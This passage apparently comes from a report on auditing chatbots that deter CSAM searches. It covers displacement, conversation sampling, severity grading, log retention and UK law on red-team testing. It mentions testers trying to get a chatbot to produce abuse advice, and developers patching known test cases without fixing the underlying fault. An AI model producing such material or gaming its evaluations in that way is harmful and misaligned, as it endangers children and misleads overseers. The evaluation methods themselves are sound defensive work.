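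Private browsing also makes it harder to distinguish a rate per session from a rate per warning. If everyone opened a new private window for each search, the two rates would be the same.

Most of the gap between Pornhub and Google remains if the chatbot's rate is calculated per session instead of per display. Pornhub sessions with a warning averaged 1.28 displays, so the rate per session would still be only about 0.02 per cent. Including clicks on the static warning's link has a larger effect, raising the estimate to about 0.09 per cent per display, but Google's rate is still about eight times higher.

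The remaining difference could come from the users, the page or the link. If half of Google's sessions came from people following the news and none of them clicked, the rate among the other half would be 1.46 per cent. Ahmia blocked the search and offered a programme that people could start at once, whereas the Pornhub chatbot sent many users to a helpline that had closed for the night. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

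Comparisons within one service are more reliable if it counts clicks the same way throughout. To compare two services, researchers would need to show the same page and link on both, count clicks per browser, and have experts estimate how many of the flagged searches were really for CSAM.

### People who continue elsewhere

A chatbot might reduce searches on one site by sending people to another. Suppose it lowers the share of browsers that search again within 30 days from 18 to 15 per cent, which is 3,000 fewer for every 100,000. If 2,000 of those went on searching elsewhere, only 1,000 would have stopped, but the site's logs would be the same as if all 3,000 had.

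More data from the same site can't show whether people moved to other companies' sites, because its logs don't include those visits. Random assignment can't show this either, but all three groups meet the same block, so any difference in displacement between them must come from the chatbots.

Researchers could measure displacement by recording volunteers' browsing across many sites. Cheng and Yom-Tov used data of this kind to study suicide searches. However, people who look for CSAM are unlikely to volunteer, and those who do may behave differently because they know they are being recorded. The researchers would also need a plan for handling evidence of crimes.

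Linked services could provide larger numbers. Aylo owns several pornography sites and could check whether browsers assigned to a chatbot on one site set off more warnings on the others. Separate companies could match scrambled account details and share only group totals, but this would leave out everyone who had not logged in. They could also introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen regions and compare searches on several services there with searches in other regions. This would avoid matching individuals but miss the dark web, where the software hides users' locations.

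Surveys can reach people on the dark web. Ahmia could ask people whose searches it blocks whether a warning on another site had led them there. Their answers could confirm that some people move to the dark web after seeing a warning, but not what proportion do, because people who stopped searching would never see the survey. Umbach and colleagues also suggest asking people at risk how they would react to a warning, though people may predict their own behaviour badly.

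The most practical first trial would combine a check across one owner's sites with a survey on Ahmia. It would still miss people who moved to private messages or file-sharing networks.

### Choosing which conversations to check

The Pornhub chatbot had about 1,650 conversations in 18 months, or roughly 92 a month, which is few enough for auditors to read them all. On a busier service they would need a random sample, which they should draw themselves so that the operator cannot choose the conversations that went well.

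Most conversations in a simple random sample would be button presses rather than typed messages. In the Pornhub trial, a sample of 132 conversations probably included only about 26 typed ones, of which 13 had a shortcoming. Even if the sample was random, the true share of typed conversations with a shortcoming could be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Auditors should therefore sample typed conversations separately. They should also read every high-risk one if there are few enough, including those that mention suicide, a child in danger, past abuse or a user under 18.

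To estimate an overall failure rate, they then have to weight each sample by how common its conversations are. Suppose 1 per cent of button conversations and 20 per cent of typed ones go wrong. If typed conversations make up a fifth of the total, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

Simply combining two samples of equal size would give 10.5 per cent.

Software can flag high-risk conversations, but it will miss some. Reading a random sample of the unflagged typed messages is the only way to find out how many.

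### Grading the failures

Two people should rate each conversation without knowing each other's scores or, where possible, which version of the chatbot produced it. At least one should be a clinician who has worked with people at risk of offending. A third person can settle disagreements.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most conversations are acceptable. If each rater passes 90 per cent of conversations, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

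*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agree 90 per cent of the time would have a kappa of only 0.44, a sign that the definitions of failure need work.

The raters also need to grade how serious each failure is, because 99 polite replies don't make up for one that ignores a suicidal user. A possible scale is:

| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
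| Minor | Clumsy or irrelevant reply that does no harm | Correct at the next update |
| Moderate | User asks how to stop and gets no link to help | Correct within days |
| Serious | False promise of confidentiality, or accusation against a victim | Switch off the affected replies until fixed |
| Critical | Ignores a suicidal message, excuses abuse or helps someone find CSAM | Switch off the chatbot and investigate |

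### No failures in 300 conversations

A chatbot that has no critical failures in 300 audited conversations could still fail in others. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 conversations is about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* conversations without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

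The limit is therefore 1 per cent for 300 conversations, 0.1 per cent for 3,000, and about 10 per cent for 30 high-risk conversations. A chatbot could make no mistakes in 30 conversations with suicidal people and still be too dangerous to run unattended.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the raters recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80 per cent, the limit for 300 conversations would rise to 1.25 per cent. The chatbot must also stay the same while the conversations are collected. This is difficult because collecting 300 typed conversations at the Pornhub trial's rate would take about 16 months, and the replies of that trial's chatbot kept changing.

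The makers therefore need a fixed set of simulated conversations to run before every change to the model, its instructions or the prewritten text. They should run each one several times, since a generative chatbot can answer the same message differently. They should also keep some conversations hidden from the developers, who could otherwise fix the known examples without fixing the underlying problem. After each change, they should audit real conversations again, because simulated users won't type everything that real users do. Each log should record which version of the chatbot produced it.

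### Keeping logs and giving auditors access

The evaluators of the Pornhub chatbot got access to its logs only in early 2023, almost a year after its launch, when most of the earlier conversations were inaccessible. The Internet Watch Foundation first gave them monthly totals that did not match the figures in the software. It then supplied another set, which Scanlan and colleagues assumed was correct. Auditors with access to the original logs from the first day could have found the discrepancy sooner and saved a proper sample.

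A short retention period protects users and need not prevent an audit. Auditors could draw a sample every week, remove names and other identifying details, and store it separately under strict access rules. The operator could delete the remaining conversations after 30 days and the sample once the auditors had resolved any disagreements. The auditors would need to keep only the scores, the version numbers and short descriptions of failures. Measuring the trial's 30-day outcome would require a separate record of warnings, but not the text of the conversations.

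A company may have to keep material that it is required to report to the police. British regulations adopted in 2026 require services on which users share content to keep the reference number of a child abuse report for five years and the associated content and user data for one year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State adopted Online Safety CSEA Content Reporting*. A chatbot operator should find out whether these rules apply before setting an automatic deletion date.

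Auditors should not report to the people who wrote the replies, and their contract should let them publish bad results. A company can protect commercial secrets and users' privacy by making auditors work on its computers and checking that their publications identify nobody, but it should not be able to remove findings because they are embarrassing.

### What testers may legally do

Testing whether an AI model refuses requests for CSAM can be a crime if the model complies. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that British testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament adds that developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that an intervention works.

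Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem by allowing the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations can set conditions and fees, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions. Ministers plan to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

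The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise testers. They do not appear to have made any regulations yet, so the defence is probably not available to anyone planning such tests in Britain.

The law also matters for chatbots that produce only text. The Act allows a testing defence for offences that include sending indecent messages and possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning written advice about abusing children. A tester who persuaded a chatbot to write such advice and saved the transcript could be in possession of illegal material.

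Testers can do most of the audit without taking that risk. They can write as a person who wants to stop, a frightened teenager, a worried parent or someone who denies having searched for CSAM. They can turn off image generation and file uploads, and leave attempts to obtain illegal material to authorised organisations. They should agree on their test accounts and search terms with the company in advance, so that it doesn't report the testers to the police or count them as users in the trial.
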